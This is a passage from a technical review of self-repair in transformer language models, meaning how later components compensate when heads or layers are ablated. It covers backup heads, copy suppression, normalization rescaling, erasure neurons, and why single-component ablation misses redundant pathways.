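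For many heads in Pythia 1B, removing the head hurt the model less than its direct effect would predict, even on average over all million tokens. Since most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, Rushing and Nanda also measured each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. In all the models, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on these tokens, though heads in the same layer differed widely. These results describe heads at their most active, so they are weak evidence about a typical head on a typical token.

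The repair was incomplete on average, and ablating these heads still produced a small but noticeable loss. The amount of repair also varied widely between tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four hand-picked heads in Pythia 410M. Two of them, 20.6 and 22.11, showed clear self-repair on average, but on single tokens the amount ranged from far less than the head's direct effect to far more. When it was more, the correct logit rose after the ablation, so the model did better on that token without the head.

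For the other two heads, 20.14 and 23.1, the direct effect on a token did not clearly predict the effect of removing the head. Head 20.14 often has a substantial direct effect, and Rushing and Nanda suggest that later computation may restore nearly all of it. They reject any simple rule that late heads all recover a fixed share, such as 70%. The 70% from Chinchilla is best read as an average, since the share may vary widely between prompts.

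Percentages can also mislead when a head's direct effect is small. If a head contributes 0.01 to a logit and the rest of the model's contribution happens to shift by 0.2, the head appears to be 2,000% repaired, and a few such tokens can dominate an average. Rushing and Nanda therefore capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 when estimating how much normalization contributes to self-repair. The average was about 30% of the direct effect, but the cap makes that figure ambiguous. Normalization might restore 30% on every token, or restore everything on 30% of tokens and nothing on the rest. They treat the number as a rough indication.

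### What direct effects can misread

Some measured self-repair comes from the final normalization, without any later component responding to the ablation. The normalization divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Calculations of direct effects hold this number fixed, but an ablation can change it. If removing a head shrinks the stream, the model divides by a smaller number, which makes every remaining contribution larger.

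A small change in scale is enough to produce self-repair. Suppose the correct logit is 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing that head scales up everything else by 2%. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of the 0.5 expected from the direct effect. The formula gives 0.29 of self-repair, although the outputs of the other components are unchanged.

Attention and the MLP run in parallel in Pythia models, so no component comes after a last-layer head, and only the normalization can respond when that head is ablated. Rushing and Nanda found that zero-ablating one such head in Pythia 160M could raise the correct logit on tokens where the head had been contributing positively.

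Measuring a logit difference limits the distortion, because the rescaling acts on the gap between two tokens' logits rather than on a whole logit. A 2% increase adds only 0.08 to a difference of 4. Gong and colleagues checked for this distortion in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit by holding the normalization at its values from the intact model. After they removed the name movers, about 80% of the growth in the known backup heads' ablation effect remained, so most of that growth did not depend on rescaling.

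Measurements of direct effects are also less reliable for components further from the output. The method projects a component's output onto a token's logit direction, which works best for late components because few later layers can transform their output. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this is why the compensating components found so far sit in late layers. If they are right, self-repair appears concentrated late in the network partly because of how researchers have looked for it.

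Their main objection is to the ablation itself. They asked the model to judge pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the fact asserted. If a neuron has an activation of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, the midpoint, 2, carries no information about which statement is true. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0 in both cases. For the true statement, this moves the activation below both the midpoint and the false statement's original value, which reverses the signal. For the false statement, the activation was already below the midpoint and moves further from it, which strengthens the signal.

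Ahmad and colleagues put every ablation on one scale, which they call the dose:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $v$ is the value the ablation imposes, $m$ is the midpoint, and $\Delta$ is the activation on the partner statement minus the activation on the statement itself. The intact model is at 1, a neuron with no signal at 0, and a full swap with the partner at −1. In the example, zero ablation gives −2 for the true statement and +2 for the false one. Mean ablation and resampling also give different doses on different prompts.

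The dose matters because later components reacted in proportion to it. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 neurons and other small units downstream of the neurons that carried the verdict, and 68 of them changed their contribution reliably and almost linearly for doses between −1 and 1. Two ablations of the same component can therefore produce different amounts of apparent self-repair if they disturb the model by different amounts. Uneven doses might also explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found between tokens, but this is a guess, since Ahmad and colleagues studied only one kind of true-or-false question and did not repeat the measurements on general text.

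### Newer and larger models

Few studies have measured how much self-repair occurs in newer or larger models. The most detailed is *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether large models tolerate damage as well as small ones do. It uses IOI prompts and six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order.

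They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and compared two quantities: the direct contribution they had removed, $D$, and the fall in the logit difference that resulted, $H$. An exact identity connects them:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$R$ is the gain from heads that normally suppress the answer but now suppress it less. $B$ is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the part due to the final normalization. The total repair is $R + B + N$.

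When Gupta and colleagues removed the ten strongest retrieval heads from each model, repair fell from about 80% of the removed contribution at 410 million parameters to about 29% at 12 billion. But the ten heads contributed 1.3 logits in some models and as much as 3.7 in others. For a fairer comparison, the researchers adjusted the ablation to remove roughly 0.8 logits from every model and measured the result on 2,000 new prompts. The share restored is $(D - H)/D$.

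| Pythia model | Contribution removed ($D$) | Fall in logit difference ($H$) | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

On average, the three smaller models ended with a slightly larger logit difference than before the damage, so overshooting is not confined to scattered tokens. The three larger models recovered less than half of the logit difference they had lost.

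The table does not establish a smooth decline with size, because most of the drop falls between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters and there is only one trained model at each size. The statistical intervals Gupta and colleagues report cover variation between prompts, not between separately trained models of the same size.

Gupta and colleagues got a similar result when they rounded the heads' weights to 4-bit precision, which is milder damage than deleting the heads. Engineers round weights this way to make models cheaper to run. In Pythia, the share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest. In OPT, a model family from Meta, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion.

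Components can also respond substantially to an ablation even when the net figure is low. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the surviving heads, excluding the suppressing ones, added only 0.07 logits in total after the ablation. Yet when Gupta and colleagues held 34 of the most helpful heads at their outputs from the intact model, the loss grew by 0.30. The net figure combines gains and losses, and it omits the effect of each head's response on later components. Large models may therefore still have protective responses whose benefits other changes partly cancel, a possibility that Gupta and colleagues leave for future tests.

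Pythia 6.9B recovered about a third of the loss, while the Chinchilla model, which is about the same size, recovered about 70%. But the studies also differed in what they ablated (heads or whole layers), how they ablated it (zero ablation or resampling), the task (copying a name or recalling a fact) and the metric (a logit difference or a single logit). We therefore can't tell from these two numbers how much of the gap comes from the models.

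Studies of more recent models mostly test whether self-repair occurs rather than measure how much. Gupta and colleagues found repair in Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, using the same accounting. Ahmad and colleagues studied instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In all four, they found later units that opposed the verdict less once its main source was disturbed, but they did not calculate what share of the loss the model recovered. Normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. This is compatible with the earlier estimate of around 30%, because replacing a neuron's value with its value from a partner statement need not shrink the residual stream as deleting a head can.

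Gong and colleagues tested their backup search on induction heads in eight models outside the GPT-2 family. In every model, adding the heads the search selected completed the circuit better than adding random heads. This is also evidence that backups exist, but it doesn't measure how much self-repair occurs.

Related effects occur outside language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) tests models that make predictions from tables of data. Skipping a layer often caused an immediate drop in performance that later layers made up, but one model, TabPFN(2.5), typically did not recover from the loss of an early layer. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares real ablations with random disturbances of equal size in a vision model that mixes attention with another architecture. Compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, and the size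 of the disturbance alone did not explain it.

### How common it is, and how large

None of these studies gives the proportion of heads, or of tokens, for which self-repair occurs. Rushing and Nanda come closest, but their clearest results cover late heads on the tokens where those heads matter most. They also note informally that previous token heads and induction heads do not seem to be repaired. Gong and colleagues' results suggest that induction heads can have backups, so that observation needs a systematic test. Heads that act mainly through other heads are also hard to assess, because self-repair as defined here covers only the loss of a direct effect.

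The amount of self-repair is just as unsettled. Averages range from about 30% of the removed contribution to well over 100%, depending on the model, task and ablation method. Researchers have good evidence that self-repair is widespread among late components in models of up to 12 billion parameters, but they have no correction factor for converting the measured effect of an ablation into the component's original contribution.

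## How other components compensate, and why training may produce this

An ablation doesn't change the model's weights, so every later component applies the same function as before to a residual stream that now lacks one contribution. Some of the resulting changes in these components' outputs favour the right answer. Researchers have identified at least five ways this happens. Backup heads and redistributed attention draw on another source of the missing information. The other three (final normalization, weaker suppression by negative heads and weaker erasure by MLP layers) can reduce the ablation's effect without any component taking over the ablated component's role.

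### Takeover and release

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show why this difference matters. Its output is

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

where $u$ is the input, $x$ is the output of the component under study and $f$ is the response of later computation. In the intact model $x = u$, and ablation sets $x$ to 0.

One possible response is erasure, $f = -x$, which makes the output $y$ equal 0 with or without the ablation. Another is takeover, where $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise, so the output is $u$ with or without the ablation. Under both responses the component has a direct effect of $u$ and a total effect of zero, so the usual formula gives complete self-repair. But only takeover requires another source of $u$, because under erasure $u$ never reaches the output.

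Erasure in real models is usually partial. As an invented example, suppose that a name mover adds 3 to the logit difference, a later head subtracts a third of whatever the name mover wrote, and nothing else in the model distinguishes the two names. The intact logit difference is 3 − 1 = 2. Without the name mover, the later head has nothing to subtract and the difference is 0. Removing the name mover therefore lowers the difference by 2, rather than the 3 expected from its direct effect. Self-repair is 1, or a third of the removed contribution, even though the model can no longer distinguish the names.

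Positive self-repair therefore doesn't show that another component can do the task. It can come from release, where a component that normally works against the answer does so less. Takeover, where a component's own support for the answer grows, is better evidence that another component can do the task.

### Final normalization

The final normalization, called LayerNorm in GPT-2 and Pythia, divides the residual stream $r$ by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length. (Researchers can fold its other, linear parts into the neighbouring weights.) If $v$ is the correct token's vector in the output matrix, then, leaving out a constant,

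$$\text{logit} = \frac{v \cdot r}{S}$$

Suppose that an ablation changes the stream by $\delta$ and that no other component responds. The length changes too, so the model now divides by $S'$. Rushing and Nanda derive the change in the logit:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \frac{v \cdot (r + \delta)}{S'} - \frac{v \cdot r}{S} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE} = v \cdot \delta / S$ is the expected change with the scale held fixed. Subtracting $\Delta\text{DE}$ from both sides gives the self-repair due to normalization:

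$$\text{self-repair} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE})$$

The second bracket is the logit that would remain without rescaling. Normalization multiplies this logit by $S/S'$, so it produces self-repair when the residual stream's norm shrinks and the logit is positive.

As a two-dimensional example, let the head contribute (7, 0) and everything else (9, 12), let $v$ be (20, 0), and let $S$ equal the stream's length.

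| | Stream | $S$ | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | (16, 12) | 20 | 16 |
| Head removed, scale held fixed | (9, 12) | 20 | 9 |
| Head removed, scale recomputed | (9, 12) | 15 | 12 |

The head's direct effect is 7, but the logit falls by only 4. Self-repair accounts for the other 3, which matches the formula: (20/15 − 1) × 9 = 3. The rest of the model still contributes (9, 12).

Removing a vector from the residual stream shortens the stream unless the vector points strongly enough against the rest. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the stream shortens most when the removed head strongly supports the correct token, because other components are then likely to support that token too, and their outputs point partly in the same direction as the head's. An unrelated replacement output rarely lines up with the stream, so it doesn't restore the lost length.

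They checked this with head 11.2 of Pythia 160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The scale factor fell on about 91% of those tokens under resampling ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Measured self-repair therefore depends partly on the ablation method.

The earlier estimate of about 30% for normalization is a share of a head's direct effect, although Rushing and Nanda describe it in their introduction as possibly 30% of self-repair. These shares can differ a lot. For example, if later computation restored 60% of a direct effect and normalization supplied 30 of those 60 percentage points, normalization would account for half of the self-repair.

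Gupta and colleagues measured a logit difference in six Pythia models and found that normalization restored between 1% and 15% of the removed contribution. In GPT-2 XL, normalization never contributed more than 0.21 logits, and its contribution turned slightly negative once the researchers had ablated more than about 140 heads.

Self-repair through rescaling is not evidence of a second pathway. Apart from a constant term, rescaling multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it cannot by itself change which of two names the model ranks higher.

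### Copy suppression

The negative heads in the IOI circuit lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have promoted. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that one of these heads, 10.7, does the same to most words in ordinary text. In "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love", partly because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

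The head's weights fit this description. McDougall and colleagues calculated the head's output when it attends to each token in the vocabulary. For 85% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten the head would suppress most. They also calculated where the head would attend if earlier components were predicting a given token, and in 96% of cases it would attend most to that same token.

To test how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed all of the head's output except what came from the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From each of those tokens, they kept only the part that lowered that token's logit. This reduced head preserved 76.9% of the original head's direct effect on the model's predictions, measured by how far the probabilities moved.

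Copy suppression would explain why the negative heads in IOI suppress "Mary" less when the name movers are removed. McDougall and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing only the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers with activations from sentences with unrelated names. Both negative heads then attended about equally to "Mary" and the first "John". The difference in attention weight was 0.08 for head 10.7 and almost zero for head 11.10.

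To measure this route's share of self-repair, they ablated the name movers and computed, for each later component $c$,

$$\frac{\text{DE}_{\text{abl}}(c) - \text{DE}(c)}{\sum_i \left[\text{DE}_{\text{abl}}(i) - \text{DE}(i)\right]}$$

which is the component's gain divided by the total gain. The two negative heads accounted for 39%. If that share held in the later experiment of Gong and colleagues, where all heads together gained 2.28 logits, the negative heads would have supplied about 0.9. That would be most of the 1.17 gained by heads outside the backup list. The two studies used different prompts and possibly different ablations, so this is only a plausible reading of the unexplained part.

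The gain comes from reduced suppression, since neither negative head normally supplies the right name. The same mechanism lets one suppressor take over from another. When an experimenter ablates head 10.7, the copied word stays in the residual stream at full strength, and head 11.10 suppresses it more. McDougall and colleagues attribute up to half of the effect that 10.7 has through other components to this interaction. Deciding whether a response counts as a second pathway therefore requires knowing what the removed component was doing, as well as the mechanism behind the response.

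### Erasure neurons

In the Chinchilla model, many MLP layers worked against the top token less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda call this response anti-erasure and found it in individual neurons of other models. (Each neuron in an MLP layer adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to its activation.)

Researchers ablated head 10.11 in Pythia 160M, which feeds directly into the final MLP layer, and picked the tokens on which that layer compensated most for the ablation. On most of these tokens, the neuron that contributed most to the repair lowered the correct logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole usually raised the correct logit, so measuring only the whole layer would have missed the neurons that lowered it.

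A few neurons often account for much of the final MLP layer's repair. Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in each of four models and ranked the neurons in that layer by how much of the head's direct effect each restored. In Llama 7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the top neuron alone restored at least 10% of that effect in over 40% of cases. They also report informally that the top few neurons could often add up to nearly all of the layer's repair.

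Roughly 40% of the layer's neurons seemed to make small changes that largely cancelled out, while the other 60% barely changed. The top neurons' combined repair can therefore exceed the layer's net repair. In Llama 7B, typically only the top-ranked neuron lowered the correct logit in the intact model, so not all the repair there was anti-erasure.

The neurons involved also change with the text. No neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens where head 10.11 was repaired most. This makes a general-purpose repair neuron unlikely, at least for that head. Rushing and Nanda suggest a connection to suppression neurons, which other researchers have found lower the probability of particular groups of related tokens. Different text would then involve different suppression neurons.

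They chose not to give an overall share for this route because small changes to the experiment could change the figure. When the repair comes only from neurons erasing less, it doesn't show whether another component can supply the answer.

### Backup heads

Backup name movers attend to names and copy them, so they can supply the answer. It is still unclear why they do this more after an ablation.

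McDougall and colleagues used the weights of GPT-2 small to calculate how each name mover's output would affect each later head's attention to 141 names. When a name mover had copied a name, backup heads tended to attend less to that name, and negative heads attended more. Ablating the name mover removes this influence, so a backup head should attend more to "Mary" and copy it more strongly.

That account is probably incomplete. Gong and colleagues found that the contribution of head 10.6 triples after the knockout. If that contribution depended only on attention to "Mary", the head's weight on that name would have to rise from 0.29 to about 0.87. But the logit difference also grows when the head attends less to "John", or when the vectors it copies from the two names change. The reported numbers aren't enough to tell these possibilities apart.

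It is also unclear which signal suppresses the backup heads. The name movers write strongly in the residual stream direction that raises the logit of "Mary". McDougall and colleagues removed just that direction from the name movers' output as it entered the queries of later heads, and most backup heads barely changed their contribution. Those backup heads must be responding largely to something else that the name movers write, which the study did not identify.

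In Pythia, the signal to backup heads seems even less direct. Gupta and colleagues compared two interventions on the heads that retrieve the right name. Full ablation removed these heads' output for every later component, and the backup heads contributed more. A path cut removed it only from the input of selected later heads, and the backup heads' contribution stayed about the same or fell slightly. But the path cut alone was enough to weaken copy suppression. Backup heads in these models apparently respond to other changes that the ablation causes, whereas copy suppression depends directly on the retrieved name. In GPT-2 small, the weights suggested a direct influence on backup heads, and it is unclear whether the disagreement comes from the models or the methods.

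This route gives better evidence for a second pathway than the other routes between components, because positive support for the answer grows, and preventing that growth increases the loss. But the backup heads replace only the last step of the IOI circuit. A head that copies "Mary" still needs a signal that "John" is the repeated name, and it may get that signal from the same S-inhibition heads as the name movers. An OR gate at one step is therefore weaker evidence for a second pathway than a separate circuit from input to output would be.

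### Softmax redistribution

Attention can also compensate within a single head. The softmax function turns the head's score for each position into an attention weight, and these weights always sum to 1. If an experimenter removes one position's score, softmax therefore redistributes that position's weight among the others.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can hide an important score. If a head gives three positions weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0, its output is the weighted average, 1. Removing the score at either of the first two positions moves its weight to the other, so the output is still 1. The output changes to 0 only when both scores are removed, because the weight then moves to the last position.

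The same effect hides the score from methods based on gradients, which estimate how the output would respond to a very small change. Let $z$ be the logit and $g_k$ the rate at which it changes with the weight on position $k$. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k (g_j - g_k)$$

Each term compares position $j$ with a position $k$ that would lose weight to it. If all positions with substantial weight are equally useful, the differences $g_j - g_k$ are close to zero for those positions, and the weights $s_k$ are close to zero for the rest. The gradient therefore nearly vanishes, even though the head relies jointly on the positions with substantial weight.

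To count cases in real models, Edin and colleagues took the 1% of attention weights that mattered most and looked for sets of two or more positions with weights above 0.01 and nearly equal values of $g$. They found such sets in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. Removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The counts depend on the thresholds, which they set only to obtain a countable sample.

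They did not measure what share of self-repair this route explains, and that share would be hard to compare with the other shares. Redistribution mainly hides components that act through another head's queries and keys, while the earlier formula covers only the loss of a component's direct effect.

Redistribution reveals that a second position holds information that can serve the same purpose, but the same head reads both positions. A circuit defined as a set of heads would therefore look the same whichever position the head used, though there might be two routes if the definition included connections between positions.

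### How the routes combine

Gupta and colleagues provide the most detailed breakdown, measuring most of these routes together. The table shows how much each source contributed to the repair in their Pythia comparison, as a percentage of the contribution removed (about 0.8 logits in each model).

| Pythia model | Copy suppression | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalization | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
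| 410M | 73% | 21% | −1% | 15% | 108% |
| 1B | −6% | 139% | −11% | 6% | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 4% | 104% |
| 2.8B | 19% | 10% | 10% | 7% | 46% |
| 6.9B | 13% | 8% | 10% | 1% | 32% |
| 12B | 9% | 8% | 9% | 6% | 32% |

The 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models both recovered more than they had lost. In the smaller model, the recovery came mainly from release. In the larger one, nearly all of it came from other heads, and one of those heads supplied at least 90% of their positive response. The total recovery does not show this difference, which is what bears on whether a second pathway exists.

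"Other heads" does not measure takeover alone, because it includes retrieval heads that the researchers left intact. It may also include weaker copy-suppressing heads, since the researchers classified only two heads in each model as copy-suppressing. The MLP column likewise combines less erasure with any new support for the answer.

The size of the release depends on how much the copy-suppressing heads were suppressing the answer before the ablation. They subtracted about 1.1 logits, or 25% of the final logit difference, in the intact 410-million-parameter model, and 0.2 logits, or 5%, in the 12-billion-parameter model. Once suppression reaches zero, release can't add any more repair unless a suppressing head starts to support the answer, as head 10.7 did in GPT-2 small.

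The routes can also substitute for one another. In the 1-billion-parameter model, Gupta and colleagues prevented the main backup head from responding by holding it at its output from the intact run. The logit difference was still 0.13 above its normal value. When they also held the copy-suppressing heads fixed, the logit difference fell to 0.82 below normal, a drop slightly larger than the contribution they had removed. The backup head probably restores the name signal normally, which keeps the suppressing heads active. With the backup head held fixed, the suppressing heads would have had less to suppress, and their weaker suppression would have compensated instead.

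The percentages can therefore change depending on which other routes are available. A source that contributes nothing in the table may contribute a lot when another is unavailable, and the 39% for copy suppression in GPT-2 small may also depend on the other responses.

### Did dropout produce the backups?

Normalization's contribution to self-repair needs no special explanation from training, because it follows from arithmetic and the size of the ablated vector. Rushing and Nanda say they first assumed that models repaired themselves by design, but became more cautious after finding that normalization contributes. Ablation can produce internal states that no input would produce, and some apparent repair may be an accidental result of this. Backup heads are harder to explain as an accident, since they copy the right name when the usual heads are missing.

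Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout causes this compensation. Dropout randomly zeroes activations during training, so a network with spare components would make fewer errors, and a later ablation would resemble what happened in training.

Dropout is not necessary for compensation, because the Chinchilla and Pythia models compensate despite being trained without it. McGrath and colleagues treat their result as disproving the dropout hypothesis, but dropout could still increase redundancy.

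Comparisons between model families don't settle that question. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia than in GPT-2 small, which would fit an effect of dropout. But the difference could also arise because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to produce logits, while Pythia doesn't. Gupta and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the suppressing heads removing 25% of the final logit difference in Pythia 410M and only 9% in GPT-2 XL. A better test would be to train two models that differ only in whether they use dropout.

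Further training can increase self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on IOI sentences steadily increased the self-repair of head 9.9, one of the name movers, until the pattern changed abruptly. The paper suggests that dropout and a general strengthening of the circuit created more backup name movers, but it did not test this. More release or a stronger original contribution from 9.9 could also raise the measured self-repair.

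In another version of this idea, McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates occasionally break a component, and that spare components help the model through the disruption. They call this "natural dropout". It could explain why models use parameters for robustness to ablation, even though no one ablates them in ordinary use.

### Iterative inference

Another explanation is that layers perform overlapping work in sequence. Under what Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a provisional prediction, and each layer reduces its remaining error. For example, several heads in different layers can copy a name. The first head to detect that the name still needs copying copies it and writes a signal that this has been done. If an experimenter ablates that head, a later head detects that the name still needs copying and copies it instead. A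 backup would then be an ordinary component whose work an earlier one usually does first.

Some evidence from name movers fits this account. Backup name movers sometimes copy names on ordinary text with nothing ablated. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups also began to copy names. The same input can therefore trigger both groups, and something between their layers suppresses the backups. McDougall and colleagues' analysis of the weights suggests that the name movers' output is part of what suppresses them.

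Rushing and Nanda also looked for heads that contribute less when their own output is already present in the residual stream. They added a head's output to the residual stream that the head reads, then ran the head again. Head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium contributed less, and the reduction grew in proportion to how much of its output they had added. Other heads contributed more, and some showed a mixture of the two effects, so this mechanism cannot describe how all heads behave.

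Some computations also seem too specialized to repeat across layers. Rushing and Nanda count multi-step circuits, such as the IOI circuit with its S-inhibition heads, as evidence against a general version of the hypothesis. The hypothesis may hold for final steps that many heads can perform, such as copying a name, but not for the earlier steps that prepare for them.

More recently, Patrawala and colleagues examined saved versions of the open model OLMo 7B and found that correction between layers develops during training. After 5% of training, neighbouring layers showed no consistent tendency to write in opposite directions. By 21%, the tendency had appeared in the middle of the network, and it later grew stronger and spread. Two other OLMo models developed it in a similar way. Because the tendency developed during pretraining, neither the architecture nor later instruction training can be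 the whole cause.

Patrawala and colleagues interpret the opposition as one layer adding candidate features and the next removing unsuitable ones. That would be a form of iterative refinement, but it resembles erasure more than takeover, because deleting one layer's candidates leaves the next layer with less to remove. GPT-2 has backup heads but not this opposition, so backup heads don't depend on it. Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link the absence of opposition in GPT-2 and Phi to dropout, which would mean that dropout discourages this kind of correction.

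### Calibration and early overconfidence

Copy suppression may exist because it improves ordinary predictions, with self-repair as a side effect. A head that limits overconfidence could improve the model's calibration, so that, for example, tokens given a probability of 70% are correct closer to 70% of the time. This fits the suggestion by Wang and colleagues that negative heads hedge the prediction.

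McDougall and colleagues found that most heads in GPT-2 small make the model's predictions more concentrated and more overconfident, and that head 10.7 reduces both effects more than any other head. They also state that removing this head would make the model underconfident, which does not fit that result. The finding shows the head's effect in the trained model, which may not be the reason it formed.

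The paper offers two other explanations. The first is that early heads copy words from the context too readily, because a word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again, and negative heads may learn to correct this. The second is that using one matrix for both input and output makes a model tend to predict the current token again, which a suppressing head could counter. This would explain why the strongest negative heads the researchers found were in models that share the matrix, but not why weaker ones also form in models with separate matrices. McDougall and colleagues describe all three explanations as speculative and suggest checking whether negative heads form at the same time as copying heads during training.

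Gupta and colleagues later estimated the logit difference after each layer by applying the model's final steps to the unfinished residual stream. In the four smaller Pythia models, the estimate favoured the right name more strongly at an intermediate layer than at the output. In the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models, it peaked at the output. They hypothesise that smaller models rely on late suppression to correct an early excess, and that larger models need less correction.

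They then followed four of the models through training, at ten saved stages each. Suppression broadly rose when the early excess rose, and both stayed weak in some periods. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but the researchers only observed the two quantities, so the result doesn't show that one caused the other. The excess also depends on the measure. When Gupta and colleagues compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the wrong name, the average score no longer peaked before the final layer. Changes in normalization between layers also contributed to the apparent fall from the peak, so suppression cannot explain all of it.

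Calibration could explain release, because a head that reduces overconfidence will suppress less when an ablation weakens the prediction. It would not by itself explain takeover, which requires a head that can find the right name. Gupta and colleagues propose intervening during training to test whether the early excess causes suppression to develop. The origin of backup heads would need a separate experiment, such as comparing models with and without dropout.

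## Why removing one component at a time misses redundant pathways

Self-repair makes an important component look less important than it is. Single ablations are even worse at revealing a backup, because a backup contributes little while the primary component works, so removing it does little damage. A toy model with two components shows both problems.

### A primary and its backup

Call the gap between the right answer's logit and the wrong answer's logit the margin. The primary adds $p$ to it, with $p = 2$ in the intact model. The backup adds a fraction $r$ of whatever the primary fails to add, so

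$$\text{margin} = p + r\,(2 - p)$$

The intact margin is 2 for any $r$, because there is no loss for the backup to compensate for. The table shows how far the margin falls after each ablation.

| | Remove primary | Remove backup | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r = 0$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $r = 0.7$ | 0.6 | 0 | 2 |
| $r = 1$ | 0 | 0 | 2 |

At $r = 0.7$, the primary has a direct effect of 2 but a total effect of only 0.6. At $r = 1$, removing either component alone leaves the margin unchanged, although together they produce all of it. Removing the backup alone doesn't change the margin in any row, so that test gives no information about $r$. Measuring the backup's strength requires removing the primary first. Removing the backup as well then lowers the margin by a further $2r$.

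*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects this to an old problem in the philosophy of causation. On a simple counterfactual theory, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it, then on this theory neither throw caused the break. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, Suzy's throw preempts Billy's.

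Mueller classifies backup heads as preemption, because the primary head's activity keeps the backup's contribution small. He adds that ordinary ablation finds the preempting component and misses only the preempted one. In the toy model, this is true only when $r$ is below 1. In 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of overdetermination in a large language model. He expected that several causes of one effect would usually add up, so each would be detectable.

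### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In their 2025 paper on completeness, Chen and colleagues look for this kind of redundancy in the edges of a circuit, each of which runs from a sender to a receiver. They sort edges by how the receiver combines its inputs. In an AND gate, the receiver produces its effect only when all the senders are active. In an OR gate, one active sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, every sender contributes its own share.

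Two inputs are enough to show which gates an intervention can detect. Write $g(a_1, a_2)$ for the receiver's effect on the output, where an input is 1 at its clean value and 0 at its corrupted value. Noising starts with both inputs on and turns one off. Denoising starts with both off and turns one on. For the first input,

$$\text{noising effect} = g(1,1) - g(0,1)$$

$$\text{denoising effect} = g(1,0) - g(0,0)$$

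| Gate | Both inputs off | One on | Both on | Noising effect | Denoising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The gates are symmetric in their inputs, so the same values hold for the second input. Noising one input at a time therefore detects both inputs of an AND gate and neither input of an OR gate. Denoising does the reverse, and both methods detect both inputs of an ADDER gate.

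A network can build such gates from ordinary nonlinear functions. Let $s$ be the sum of the two inputs, and let $\text{ReLU}(x)$ equal $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Then $\text{ReLU}(s-1)$ is an AND gate and $1-\text{ReLU}(1-s)$ is an OR gate. The OR gate's output stays at 1 once $s$ reaches 1, so when both inputs are on and $s$ is 2, a small change to either has no effect. Gradient-based methods therefore miss the inputs too.

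How much of an OR gate a search recovers by noising depends on the algorithm. Chen and colleagues compare three:

- ACDC (2023) tests edges one after another and leaves each rejected edge ablated. At a two-input OR gate it rejects whichever edge it tests first, and the remaining edge then becomes essential.
- EdgePruning (2024) learns a mask over all the edges at once, under pressure to preserve the output with few edges. It also keeps one input, and the mask's starting values determine which.
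- EAP, or edge attribution patching (2024), uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect while every other edge stays intact. It misses both inputs.

Denoising solves the problem only when each input carries its signal in the clean run, which a dormant backup does not. Denoising restores the backup's clean-run output, which is 0 in the toy model because the primary was working. Single-component noising and denoising therefore both miss the backup. In GPT-2 small, denoising could restore the modest contribution that the backup name movers make in the intact model, but not the larger one they make after the knockout. Finding the larger contribution requires disabling the primary components first, as methods designed for dormant backups do.

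### Separating the gates

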